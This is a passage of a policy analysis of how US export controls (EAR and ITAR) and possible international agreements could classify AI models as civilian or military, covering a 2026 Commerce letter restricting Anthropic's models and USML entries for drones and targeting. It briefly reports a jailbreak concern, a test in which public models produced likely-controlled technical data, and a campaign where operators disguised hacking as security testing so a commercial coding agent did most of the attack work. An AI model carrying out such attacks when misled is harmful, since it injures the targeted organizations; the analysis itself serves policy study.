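| Criteria | None published | Public wording that companies can apply to their own products |
| Ways to object | Negotiation, a license application or a lawsuit | Public comments if BIS invites them, and requests for classification |
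| Who must comply | One company, for two named models | Everyone who exports an item that fits the entry |

The best argument for a letter is speed. If a jailbreak gives users dangerous help with hacking, officials cannot spend months negotiating the wording of an entry. But the haste also made the control much broader in practice than its terms. Lutnick restricted only foreign nationals' access, and Americans lost theirs too because Anthropic had no time to build a way to tell the two groups apart.

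Without criteria, it was hard to know whether the government was treating companies equally. The four House members asked whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight ones, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the demonstrated capability could not by itself explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

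Anthropic's history with the administration made the problem worse. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the action was a security decision or retaliation.

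Anthropic had no clear route of appeal. The House members had to ask who could restore access and what the company would need to show. A company that disagrees with a commodity jurisdiction ruling can appeal to two named officials. But Anthropic got both models back in 18 days, while the median ruling in GAO's audit took 118. Its technical staff met with officials almost every day, which a small developer might not have been able to arrange.

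Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in the temporary 0Y521 series once it knows which technical parameters concern it. BIS could act quickly this way and still cover every developer. Defense and State would have to agree, which would add some of the review that the letter lacked. Defining the parameters would be difficult because officials would need to describe a dangerous model in terms that other companies could apply to their own models.

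### The framework nobody could read

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, on June 2, ten days before the letter. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order makes this review voluntary and explicitly forbids mandatory licensing.

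Cooperation with the government soon began to look less voluntary. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. In July the administration approved a broad release. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

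Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway, but this remark makes it hard to call the process purely voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) does too, and adds that its author predicted this when Trump signed the order.

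The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that large companies had previewed the framework, while the government had largely left out open-source developers.

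The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes using training compute or a classified capability assessment only as a first screen. Officials would then test for dangerous capabilities, check for significant changes after training, and consider how the developer plans to release the model. Because the capability assessment could stay classified, developers might still not know exactly what would trigger a review, but they would know what kinds of evidence officials would consider.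 In October, only people who had seen the framework could know this.

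## Deciding whether an AI system is a munition

The June 2026 letter left Anthropic's models under the Commerce Department's rules. An AI system could still come under the State Department's if an entry on the USML already describes it or if officials add it to the list.

DDTC seems to have published no guidance on classifying AI models, and no commodity jurisdiction ruling on one is widely known. State publishes little more than names and short descriptions with its rulings, so a ruling on an AI product could have gone unnoticed. For now, developers have to apply entries and definitions written mostly for hardware and conventional software.

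### Entries that could cover AI

The USML has no category for AI, but the July 2026 text on eCFR has many entries for things that AI systems now do. These are the most relevant:

| Paragraph | What it covers | Uses "specially designed"? |
|---|---|---|
| IV(h)(1) | Guidance and flight control systems for missiles, bombs and torpedoes | Yes |
| VI(f)(4) | Control systems for crewless vessels that perceive hazards and navigate around them on their own | No |
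| VIII(h)(8) | Flight control systems that avoid hostile threats without input from a pilot | No |
| VIII(h)(12) | Control systems for drones that can swarm | No |
| IX(b)(4) | Software that can simulate battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons | No |
| XI(a)(5)(i) | Command and communications systems that connect certain other defense articles | Yes |
| XI(b) | Intelligence software that collects or analyzes information from the electromagnetic spectrum, such as radio signals | Yes |
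| XII(a)(1) | Fire control systems, which aim weapons and time their firing | No |
| XIII(b)(3) | Military or intelligence software for breaking codes | No |
| XVII(a) | Anything classified for national security that is not listed elsewhere | No |
| XXI(a) | Anything State adds before it has written a proper entry | No |

Most of these entries do not use the term "specially designed", so a developer cannot avoid them by proving that it also intended the system for civilian buyers.

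An entry based on what an item can do may also cover civilian products. An uncrewed cargo ship has to detect hazards, steer around them and obey the rules of navigation, and paragraph VI(f)(4) describes almost exactly these abilities. State sometimes narrows such entries later. It added large underwater drones to the list in 2025, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that an interim rule narrowed the controls on certain underwater drones, effective October 19, 2026.

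Some of the wording in XI(b), the entry for intelligence software, is temporary. In August 2026, the State Department extended the current wording for two years. Unless the department acts again, the entry will lose the word "software" and the phrase "analyze and produce information from" on August 30, 2028.

A program can also fall under the ITAR without its own entry on the USML. Most USML categories cover technical data directly related to the items in them, and eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data to include software "directly related to defense articles". The ITAR do not define "directly related", and the releases in the "specially designed" test do not apply to that standard.

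### Four systems, from easiest to hardest

The table gives the likely results for four kinds of AI system. Results marked "interpretation" are readings of the rules that DDTC has not confirmed.

| System | Deciding paragraph | On the USML? | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that flies a drone swarm | VIII(h)(12), or VIII(i) if sold on its own | Yes | Settled for complete control systems, interpretation for software alone |
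| Open-weight model fine-tuned on targeting data | XII(f) | Yes, if it helps to aim a weapon | Interpretation |
| Version for defense and intelligence customers | XVII(a) or XI(b) | Yes, if it is classified or built to analyze signals | Settled if classified, otherwise interpretation |
| General-purpose frontier model | None, though State could use XXI(a) | No | Interpretation |

Control software for a military drone swarm clearly qualifies as a munition under paragraph VIII(h)(12), which covers systems that let drones avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" without human input. The paragraph also lists coordinated targeting for weaponized drones.

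Suppose a company sells a system that lets 50 drones search a forest for missing hikers and change formation when smoke blocks the way. The drones carry no weapons, but the entry doesn't require any. The entry also doesn't explicitly limit "operational" to military operations, though the company could argue that the word means that. A light show is easier to exclude because its drones follow paths programmed in advance.

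If the company sells only the software, an official might question whether a program is a "system". Even if it is not, the software would probably fall under paragraph VIII(i), which covers technical data directly related to the control system, including software.

**A model for targeting.** Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model on drone video so that it ranks vehicles as targets and passes their coordinates to a gun. The gun's fire control system is on the USML under XII(a)(1), and XII(f) covers the model because it is software directly related to that system. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) similarly describes AI that identifies targets or guides weapons as unlikely to be commercially separable from the weapon.

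The original model stays public, but the developer's fine-tuned weights are a new item, and posting them online without approval could be an unlicensed export.

The result would probably change if the model only found vehicles in satellite photographs. A traffic planner could use it too, and Friling Law lists satellite-image analysis among the products that may fall under the EAR. Commerce's temporary 2020 entry also covered software for training models to analyze such images. The most important factor is how closely the developer has tied the model to a weapon.

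Friling Law also suggests that AI software becomes technical data if someone has "adapted, or modified" it for a defense article. This resembles the standard the State Department replaced in 2013, but the firm's caution is understandable because "directly related" has no definition and no releases.

Some AI models are versions made for defense and intelligence customers, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and Scale AI's Defense Llama, which is based on Meta's open-weight model Llama. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes AI companies working with militaries to fine-tune commercial models on military data. Selling a model to the Pentagon does not make it a munition, since the Pentagon also buys ordinary commercial goods. The classification depends on the model's training and contracts, the details of which are often known only to the developer and the customer.

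If the government classifies the model itself for national security reasons, the model is a defense article regardless of what it does. Paragraph XVII(a) covers it if no other entry does. Officials might well classify a model trained on secret documents, because models can memorize and repeat parts of their training data.

If the model is unclassified but the developer trained it to analyze intercepted radio signals for intelligence agencies, XI(b) probably covers it. The training gave the model the controlled ability, and a developer that intended it only for intelligence customers could not use the mixed-use release. A model that summarizes ordinary staff reports would fall outside XI(b). It is less clear whether summarizing the transcript of an intercepted call counts as producing information from the electromagnetic spectrum.

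Pentagon funding can also affect whether an AI system is a munition. Paragraph XI(a)(7) covers electronic systems that are still in development under a Defense Department contract, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military applications. The paragraph doesn't mention software, but XI(d) covers software directly related to such a system. Whether a model under development is a defense article could therefore depend on whether the contract includes that statement.

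No entry describes a general-purpose model, one that translates novels, writes programs and answers medical questions. Such a model may be able to help break codes, but XIII(b)(3) covers only "military or intelligence" products, and XI(b) requires the software to be specially designed for intelligence purposes.

Paragraph IX(b)(4) is harder to rule out, because it covers software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management, and anyone can ask a chatbot to play out a battle. Read literally, it would also cover spreadsheets and many video games, which State surely did not intend. A note excludes some combat games, but it applies only to the paragraph on training equipment. The sensible reading is that IX(b)(4) covers only software made for military simulation, but State did not write that limit into the text.

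If the USML doesn't cover a model, its developer would turn to the CCL, which has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. If no other CCL entry covers it, even one of the most capable AI models in the world is classified as EAR99, the same category as ordinary goods such as office chairs. Commerce could still require a license for exports to particular users, or send a single company a letter requiring it to get one.

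### Why weights fit the tests badly

Fine-tuning can change a model's classification with very little computation. By the usual formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of targeting data would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸, about 1.5 million times fewer. Turning an airliner into a bomber takes a factory, but a small firm could afford to fine-tune a model this way.

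SIPRI divides model development into four stages: setting goals, preparing data, choosing a learning method and training the weights. Fine-tuning repeats much of this on a small scale with different goals and data, so it makes sense to classify the fine-tuned model separately. The developer can store the changes in a small separate file that users add to the public weights. That file might be a defense article while the public weights stay free to download.

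Comparing "form" and "fit" is also of little use. A fuel pump made for a bomber may differ visibly from one made for an airliner, but a targeting model and the civilian model it came from can have the same architecture, file size and interface. They differ only in their weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by looking at them. An older version of the ITAR's definition of software, on FindLaw, lists algorithms, logic flow and application programs, among other things. The list is open-ended, so it could include weights, but nobody wrote it with them in mind.

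This leaves function and performance, which officials can measure only by testing the model. The rules don't specify which tests to use. They also don't specify whether safeguards should be on or off during testing, although Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Whether weights are software or information matters less under the ITAR than under the EAR, because technical data under the ITAR can include both. But information must be "required" for something such as designing or operating a defense article, while software need only be directly related to one. The "specially designed" test applies to software but not to information.

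Hospitals, banks and armies may all use the same model, and the rules generally treat such shared use as a reason not to control an item as a munition. Under a note to Category XII, for example, certain imaging systems are not specially designed for a military user if the developer knew that civilians would use them too. The developer of a general model can easily show that it knew this. A very capable general model may therefore be easier to keep off the USML than a much weaker one trained for a single military task.

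Whether this is a serious flaw depends on whether narrow or general models are more useful to an army. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that models built for a narrow military purpose are more effective at their task. If so, the USML covers roughly the right systems, and Commerce's old compute threshold covered the wrong ones. They are probably right about some tasks, such as identifying a radar from its signal, but a large general model may well be better at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

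Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest paying more attention to training data, some of which the USML may already cover. For example, a data set that contains a listed weapon's targeting parameters could be technical data. Officials can check records of training data more easily than they can judge intentions. But a general model can learn militarily useful skills from public text and code, so a rule about controlled data would miss it. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that commercial models are particularly challenging because these models learn from civilians' personal data, which can also help a military find and track people. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models. That would also make classification much easier, since fewer models would have both military and civilian users.

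### Could hacking skill make a general model a munition?

The State Department can use Category XXI to classify an unlisted item as a munition if it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage. A developer's civilian intentions would probably have little effect on that decision.

A model with exceptional hacking skills is the most plausible candidate for a munition. The Wassenaar Munitions List includes software for military offensive cyber operations, but the U.S. Munitions List (USML) categories for military electronics and cryptography do not specifically list hacking tools. USML Category XI(b) might cover a hacking model built for an intelligence agency, since it includes software that exploits the electromagnetic spectrum "regardless of transmission medium". It would not cover a general model that learned to hack during broad training, so the State Department would need to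 use Category XXI, which is for items not listed elsewhere.

The argument for adding such a model is that a foreign agency could use it to find flaws in American systems before anyone fixed them. But banks and software companies use the same skill to find and fix those flaws. And if several companies sell similar models, or a foreign developer publishes one, no military gains much advantage from any single model.

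Putting a model on the USML would also have drastic effects, because the ITAR's rules on licenses and services would apply to a product with millions of users. State could soften these effects with exemptions for civilian uses, as it did for underwater drones.

The text of the ITAR therefore allows State to treat a general model as a munition, but State seems unlikely to do so for a model already on sale around the world. That seems more plausible for an unreleased model far better at hacking than anything available abroad. In June 2026, the government used Commerce's powers even though it feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

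### Controlled information in a model's answers

A model that isn't on the USML can still output technical data. The ITAR define technical data by its content, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model produced it. A schematic for a missile guidance system would be as useful to a foreign army in either case.

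The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute of whether public models can produce such information. The institute worked with an expert who had analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several USML categories, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category. The institute did not disclose which categories it tested, to avoid helping people get around the rules.

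This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how common it is, because the institute did not measure how often the models gave such answers. "Likely" reflects expert judgment, not a ruling by DDTC. The institute also did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. Correctness affects the legal question as well as the danger, because technical data must be "required" for something such as making or operating a defense article, and wrong instructions may not meet that condition.

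A developer could reply that its model only repeats what is already public. Just Security gives three reasons why this defense may fail:

- A model can combine scattered facts, or go beyond them, to produce information that nobody has published.
- Some of its training data may not meet the ITAR's narrow definition of "public domain". Posting something on a website, for example, does not automatically qualify.
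- An answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

The first reason is harder to apply than the second, because someone has to decide when an explanation of general engineering principles becomes specific enough to count as technical data. The second is the most awkward for developers, because much of what models learn comes from websites.

It is also unclear who exports the answer. The foreign user receives the information, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model and gives the user access. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user jailbroke its model. The reasoning about the exporter is persuasive for a company that runs its own model, but Just Security leaves aside who is responsible when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

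Companies would find these rules very hard to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is technical data, while a model answers in seconds and often cannot verify the user's nationality or location. Refusing all questions about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would make the model useless to many students and engineers. Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies, consider what foreign models can do, and not require companies to block every controlled answer. This seems sensible, since a rule that every developer breaks would give officials wide discretion over whom to punish.

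AI developers have a better solution for their own employees. An unreleased model may have fewer safeguards than the public version, so a foreign engineer who tests it could receive controlled information. Universities and defense companies already manage this risk with technology control plans, which cover matters such as staff screening, access and training. Developers could adopt similar plans and record how employees use internal models.

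The rules can also hinder safety testing. Lawfare notes that the ITAR control certain biological agents and related technical data, with few exemptions. Even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help someone weaponize anthrax may raise problems. A British expert testing an American model for this danger might therefore need the State Department's approval to discuss the results.

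### When helping a foreign military is a defense service

An engineer can also violate the ITAR without exporting a model or any technical data. eCFR's *Defense service* covers three kinds of activity:

- helping foreign persons to design, develop, modify, operate or use a defense article, among other things
- giving them technical data
- training foreign military units and forces, which includes informal instruction and military advice.

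An engineer who helps a foreign military adapt an AI model is providing a defense service if the model is a defense article. The same is true if the engineer helps install an ordinary commercial model in a listed missile or combat drone, because the help then concerns the weapon. Friling Law notes that video calls and whiteboard sessions can count as defense services even if nobody transfers a file.

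Training can be a defense service even when no defense article is involved, because paragraph IX(e)(3) of the USML expressly covers military training that is not directly related to defense articles. According to *Defense Services*, Brown University's guidance for its researchers, training or aiding a foreign military unit counts even when the information used is public. An engineer who teaches foreign officers to plan attacks with an ordinary chatbot therefore probably needs approval. Showing an army's payroll clerks how to use the same chatbot is much less likely to count as military training, though the definition does not clearly exclude it.

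A chatbot might teach a foreign soldier tactics. The definition includes correspondence courses and "media of all kinds", so State could argue that the company running the model is providing the training. But the company may not know that the soldier is using its service, and State has not explained how the rule would apply.

The rules on helping foreign intelligence agencies are less clear than those on helping foreign armies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help for foreign governments' intelligence activities "a murky area" under the current definition of a defense service. In 2024 DDTC proposed a new definition and new USML entries to cover more military, cyber and intelligence services, but the old definition was still in force in June 2026. Under that definition, fine-tuning an unlisted model to summarize a foreign spy agency's reports may not be a defense service. An engineer doing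 this work would still have to check Commerce's separate limits on what Americans may do for foreign military intelligence. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that "U.S. persons" in such rules can include companies, so an AI developer may need a license for the work even if its model is EAR99.

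## Sorting AI models between civilian and military regimes in an international agreement

Under US export rules, whether a model is classified as a munition determines which department licenses its export and how strict the licensing is. If an international agreement covered only civilian AI, the same classification could determine whether anyone outside the model's country inspects it.

### Agreements and proposals that leave out military AI

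*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its own regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

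Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI partly because private companies were developing most of the leading models. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Governments were also discussing civilian rules already, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They still wanted limits on military AI, and expected civilian standards to influence it because armed forces rely on civilian technology.

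Under their definition, AI is civilian unless a state has it built under its own "direct authority" for sensitive work, such as military or intelligence work. But they write that the distinction also depends on "the application context of the technology", and these two tests can conflict. If an air force plans strikes with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot is civilian under the definition, because no state had it built, but its application context is military.

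The EU has already enacted a military exclusion. The EU AI Act, its main law on AI, does not apply to systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether a company or a government does so. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, deals with the mixed cases:

- If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the system must comply with the Act, but the army's own use of it is exempt.
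- If someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies, and that user must make sure the system complies.
- If an army uses a civilian system for defense, that use is exempt, whether or not the army modifies the system.

Whether the law covers a program can therefore depend on whether the police or the military uses it. The ITAR, by contrast, classifies a machine gun as a defense article regardless of its use, even if it is a museum exhibit.

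The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, has an AI treaty with a looser exclusion. Governments need not apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and it does not cover national defense at all. SecurityWeek quotes both clauses and objects that in tense times a government can call almost anything national security. The European Commission (2025) notes that exempt security activities must still respect international human rights law. The EU ratified the treaty on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories.

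National laws often have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that military and security exclusions recur across its sample.

Some more recent plans for an international body draw the line somewhere other than between civilian and military uses. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield's equivalent clause for AI instead requires the agency to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". Either a military or a civilian model could meet or fail that standard.

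*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ operations, whether by a government or a company. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, whether a defense ministry or a company held it. Purpose matters in their draft mainly for exceptions, which a technical body could grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

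*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another 2025 proposal, by Robinson, for a UN-convened agency that would begin with talks between the United States and China and open by 2028. Other researchers have explored separate arms control treaties for military AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

### Four ways to draw the line

Negotiators who wanted a civilian-only agreement could classify a model by its design purpose, its capability, its end use or user, or who owns or commissioned it. The EU relies mostly on use. Trager and colleagues' definition combines ownership with purpose. Arms control treaties sometimes rely on design purpose. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

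The four systems that the US rules sort with varying certainty show how much the choice matters. Suppose the facts are these:

- A company wrote drone-swarm software at its own expense to search for missing hikers. An army has since bought a copy.
- A contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model to pick targets for a gun. No government asked for it, and nobody has bought it yet.
- A defense ministry commissioned a version of a commercial model to summarize intelligence reports. The version has no abilities that the public one lacks.
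- A company sells a general-purpose frontier model to everyone, including armed forces. The model is exceptionally good at hacking.

| System | Design purpose | Capability | End use or user | Owner or commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-swarm software | Civilian | Military | Civilian for rescuers, military for the army | Civilian |
| Targeting model | Military | Military | None yet | Civilian |
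| Version for a defense ministry | Military | Same as the public version | Military | Military |
| General-purpose frontier model | Civilian | Military, if hacking skill counts | Both at once | Civilian |

Every system's classification varies across the columns. The targeting model is the most awkward case for a rule based on ownership, because a civilian agency would be inspecting software that aims a gun. Under a rule based on capability, the most awkward case is the ministry's version, which inspectors could test at length without finding anything military about it.

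Ownership is the easiest fact to check because contracts and invoices record it, but a government can easily change it by commissioning the next model itself. "Direct authority" is also unclear where the state owns part of a company or pays for research through grants.

Classifying by design purpose works for a gun-aiming model but is little help with a general-purpose one. Developers train general-purpose models to do whatever users ask, so an honest statement of purpose would include both civilian and military work.

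End use comes closest to what people mean by "military", but it can change while the model stays the same. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about 30 organizations. The operators disguised the job as defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A rule based on end use would have classified the agent as a foreign intelligence tool in those sessions and a commercial product in all others, and Anthropic could not have known this when it released the model.

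A model's capabilities indicate fairly well how dangerous it is, but a dangerous model is not necessarily a military one. A model that can help design a virus is dangerous in a university too. Dangerous capabilities therefore justify inspecting a model, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether the civilian or the military body should inspect it. Exempting a model from civilian inspection because it did well on a test of dangerous skills would be particularly perverse.

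### When governments want the military label

American companies usually try to keep their products off the munitions list, so the US rules on evidence guard against false claims that a product is civilian.

If an agreement exempts military AI, officials have to worry that civilian models will be called military, rather than the reverse. A government that calls a model military can keep foreign inspectors away from it, avoid limits on its training and conceal how capable it is. Companies might want the exemption too. A developer facing a long safety review could offer its unreleased model to the defense ministry and ask the ministry to claim the exemption.

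Copying the US evidence rules would make it easy for a government to claim that a model is military. A defense ministry contract is good evidence of military purpose, and a government can write one whenever it likes. The US Munitions List also covers classified articles that it does not list elsewhere. In an agreement with a military exemption, the equivalent rule would let a government remove any model from inspection by classifying it.

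Europe's experience suggests that this concern is realistic. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) describes how EU governments have long sought a wide security exemption while the EU's top court has kept narrowing it. In 2020 the court held that the exemption covers only what governments do themselves, without involving private companies. The governments then wrote an exemption into the AI Act that applies to any type of entity. Civil society groups fear that governments will use it for matters such as border management.

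But under the EU wording, a company that falsely claims a model is exclusively military must give up selling it to the public. Vogiatzoglou argues that building systems only for national security, just to avoid the Act, might not be profitable. She also expects companies that serve both markets to need two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That expectation seems overstated, because an army could buy the version that complies.

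A military label may also be dangerous in wartime, because a government that declares a data center military gives its enemies an argument for attacking it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that laboratories and universities could become valid military targets if armed forces repurpose their work for autonomous weapons.

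These costs should discourage false claims about models that have many paying customers. They would be a much weaker deterrent for a model that a developer keeps for its own use, such as one that helps build the next model, because no customers would lose access and outsiders might not know the model exists. Developers would therefore be most tempted to claim the exemption for the unreleased models that an international agency would most need to see.

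### Ways to limit false claims

An agreement could treat every model as civilian until a government shows otherwise. The government might have to show that only its armed forces can use the model, that the model runs on separate machines, and that nobody sells access to it. Inspectors could check much of this from contracts, user accounts and network connections without examining the model's weights.

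This reverses the US approach, in which exporters check the munitions list first. It also resembles a rule in Scher and colleagues' draft under which inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. Unauthorized development above the agreed limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Even if a government classifies its AI honestly, a default does not limit how much of it the government can make exclusively military. An agreement could set a limit by capping the number of exempt chips, but the cap would have to be very low. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If a country had a million of them, declared 5 percent military and ran those at 40 percent of their top speed, the 50,000 exempt chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than the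 threshold in the lapsed US control on model weights.

The cap would have to be about 800 chips to keep exempt training below 10²⁵ operations a year at the same speed. Armed forces would probably reject that limit, because they also need chips to run models they already have. A higher cap would be safe only if inspectors could tell whether chips were running models or training them, and for that they would need to monitor the machines that the exemption was supposed to keep private.

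**Shared jurisdiction.** A civilian agency could inspect the general model, and a military body could oversee the versions armed forces make from it. This fits how developers work, since many military systems start as commercial models. The EU similarly regulates a system sold to both civilian and military markets but exempts its military use.

The arrangement would need good records of which model each military version came from. Khlaaf and colleagues want such records anyway, because armies cannot currently trace all the data and labor behind a commercial model. They also suggest assessing whether armed forces could build their own models without starting from a commercial one. If armed forces did so, the civilian agency would never see those models. And if states failed to agree on a military body, which seems likely given how slow arms control is, shared jurisdiction would in practice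 mean that the civilian agency inspected the general model and no one inspected the military versions.

**Reclassification after modification.** An agreement could require a new ruling whenever someone changes a model substantially, but it is difficult to decide which changes are substantial. Scher and colleagues would monitor training only above 10²² operations, roughly 2,400 times the amount needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a small set of targeting data. A limit based on computing power would miss this fine-tuning, even though it turns a civilian model into part of a weapon.

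A change of user or purpose would be a better trigger, but inspectors would usually have to rely on the developer or the government to report it. The rule should also apply only to the modified copy. If it covered the original too, a government could exempt a popular commercial model by adapting one copy for its army. For the same reason, a government should not be able to end an inspection by reclassifying the model.

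Of these options, a civilian default does the most to correct the incentive, because the government that wants the exemption must provide the evidence. Shared jurisdiction would work best when added to that default, so that making a military version of a model does not exempt the original from inspection.

### Who would settle a dispute

The US procedure works because all the departments belong to one government, and the President can settle their disputes. Two countries that disagree about how to classify a model have no equivalent authority to settle the matter.

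Letting each government judge its own claims is the easiest solution to negotiate, but a government has little reason to reject its own claims. The Council of Europe's treaty comes close to this approach because it refers to a government's own national security interests. EU law also leaves national security to each member state alone.

A court is a stronger check, and EU countries have accepted one. However, Vogiatzoglou notes that until a case reaches the court, the European Commission and national authorities will interpret the AI Act's exemption, and national practice may vary. The court has also had trouble defining the boundary between national security and public security. It treats threats to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. A developer can hardly apply that distinction when it puts a product on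 the market, because the threats its customers will face may not exist yet.

World trade law is a precedent that covers more countries. It lets a country break trade rules to protect what "it considers" its essential security interests. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could still review whether the required emergency existed. The United States rejects that view and maintains that each country decides for itself. The United States would probably take the same position on its military AI.

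Scher and colleagues would give the decisions to a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto the body's decisions. These vetoes seem likely to cause deadlock, but a disagreement would not let a large training run go ahead, because their draft also requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The most important choice may therefore be which regime applies to a model when members can't agree. If a model stays under civilian inspection until members approve an exemption, a veto keeps the inspections in place, but if a government's claim that its model is military stands until members overturn it, a veto keeps the model exempt. Negotiators could accept vetoes to satisfy the great powers and still get a workable rule if they made civilian inspection the default.

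That default would also help when rulings are slow. US commodity jurisdiction rulings have often taken months, and a developer might release a new version of a model before the agency ruled on the old one. If inspections continued in the meantime, the delay would fall on the government seeking the exemption. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training for up to 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. An agency could use a similar power to bring a new model under inspection while it considered the case.

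Trager and colleagues would avoid most rulings on individual models by having the organization assess each country's regulatory system. This would be faster and would expose fewer company secrets. But each country would then sort its own models, and auditors would have to notice if it classified too many as military, which they might not be able to do. The survey of 20 jurisdictions left out defense because governments often do not publish the relevant rules, and outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule.

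Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, but not remove data or storage devices. This might satisfy a company worried about trade secrets, but a defense ministry would worry that a foreign inspector could learn something important just by reading the data. The ministry is more likely to accept checks on where a model runs and who can use it.

### What the nuclear and chemical regimes do instead

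Nuclear exporters also have two lists, but they do not divide civilian items from military ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's "trigger list" covers nuclear material and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment centrifuges. Exporting these items triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the receiving country. A second list, adopted in 1992, covers items with other industrial uses, such as certain machine tools. Exporters need a license for these items, but the sale alone does not trigger inspections.

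Most items on the trigger list go to civilian nuclear power programs. The list sets out which items are important enough to inspect, and inspectors then check whether anyone has diverted them to weapons. A similar list for AI could cover large training clusters and the most capable models without anyone having to decide first whether each was military.

The nuclear regime has an exemption that lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, chiefly submarine fuel. The country must tell the IAEA how much it is withdrawing and agree on arrangements with the agency, but the agency does not approve the military activity or see classified details about it. Australia and Brazil have opened talks on such arrangements. This is a good model for an AI exemption because the government must declare what it is withholding, even though it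 can keep the details secret.

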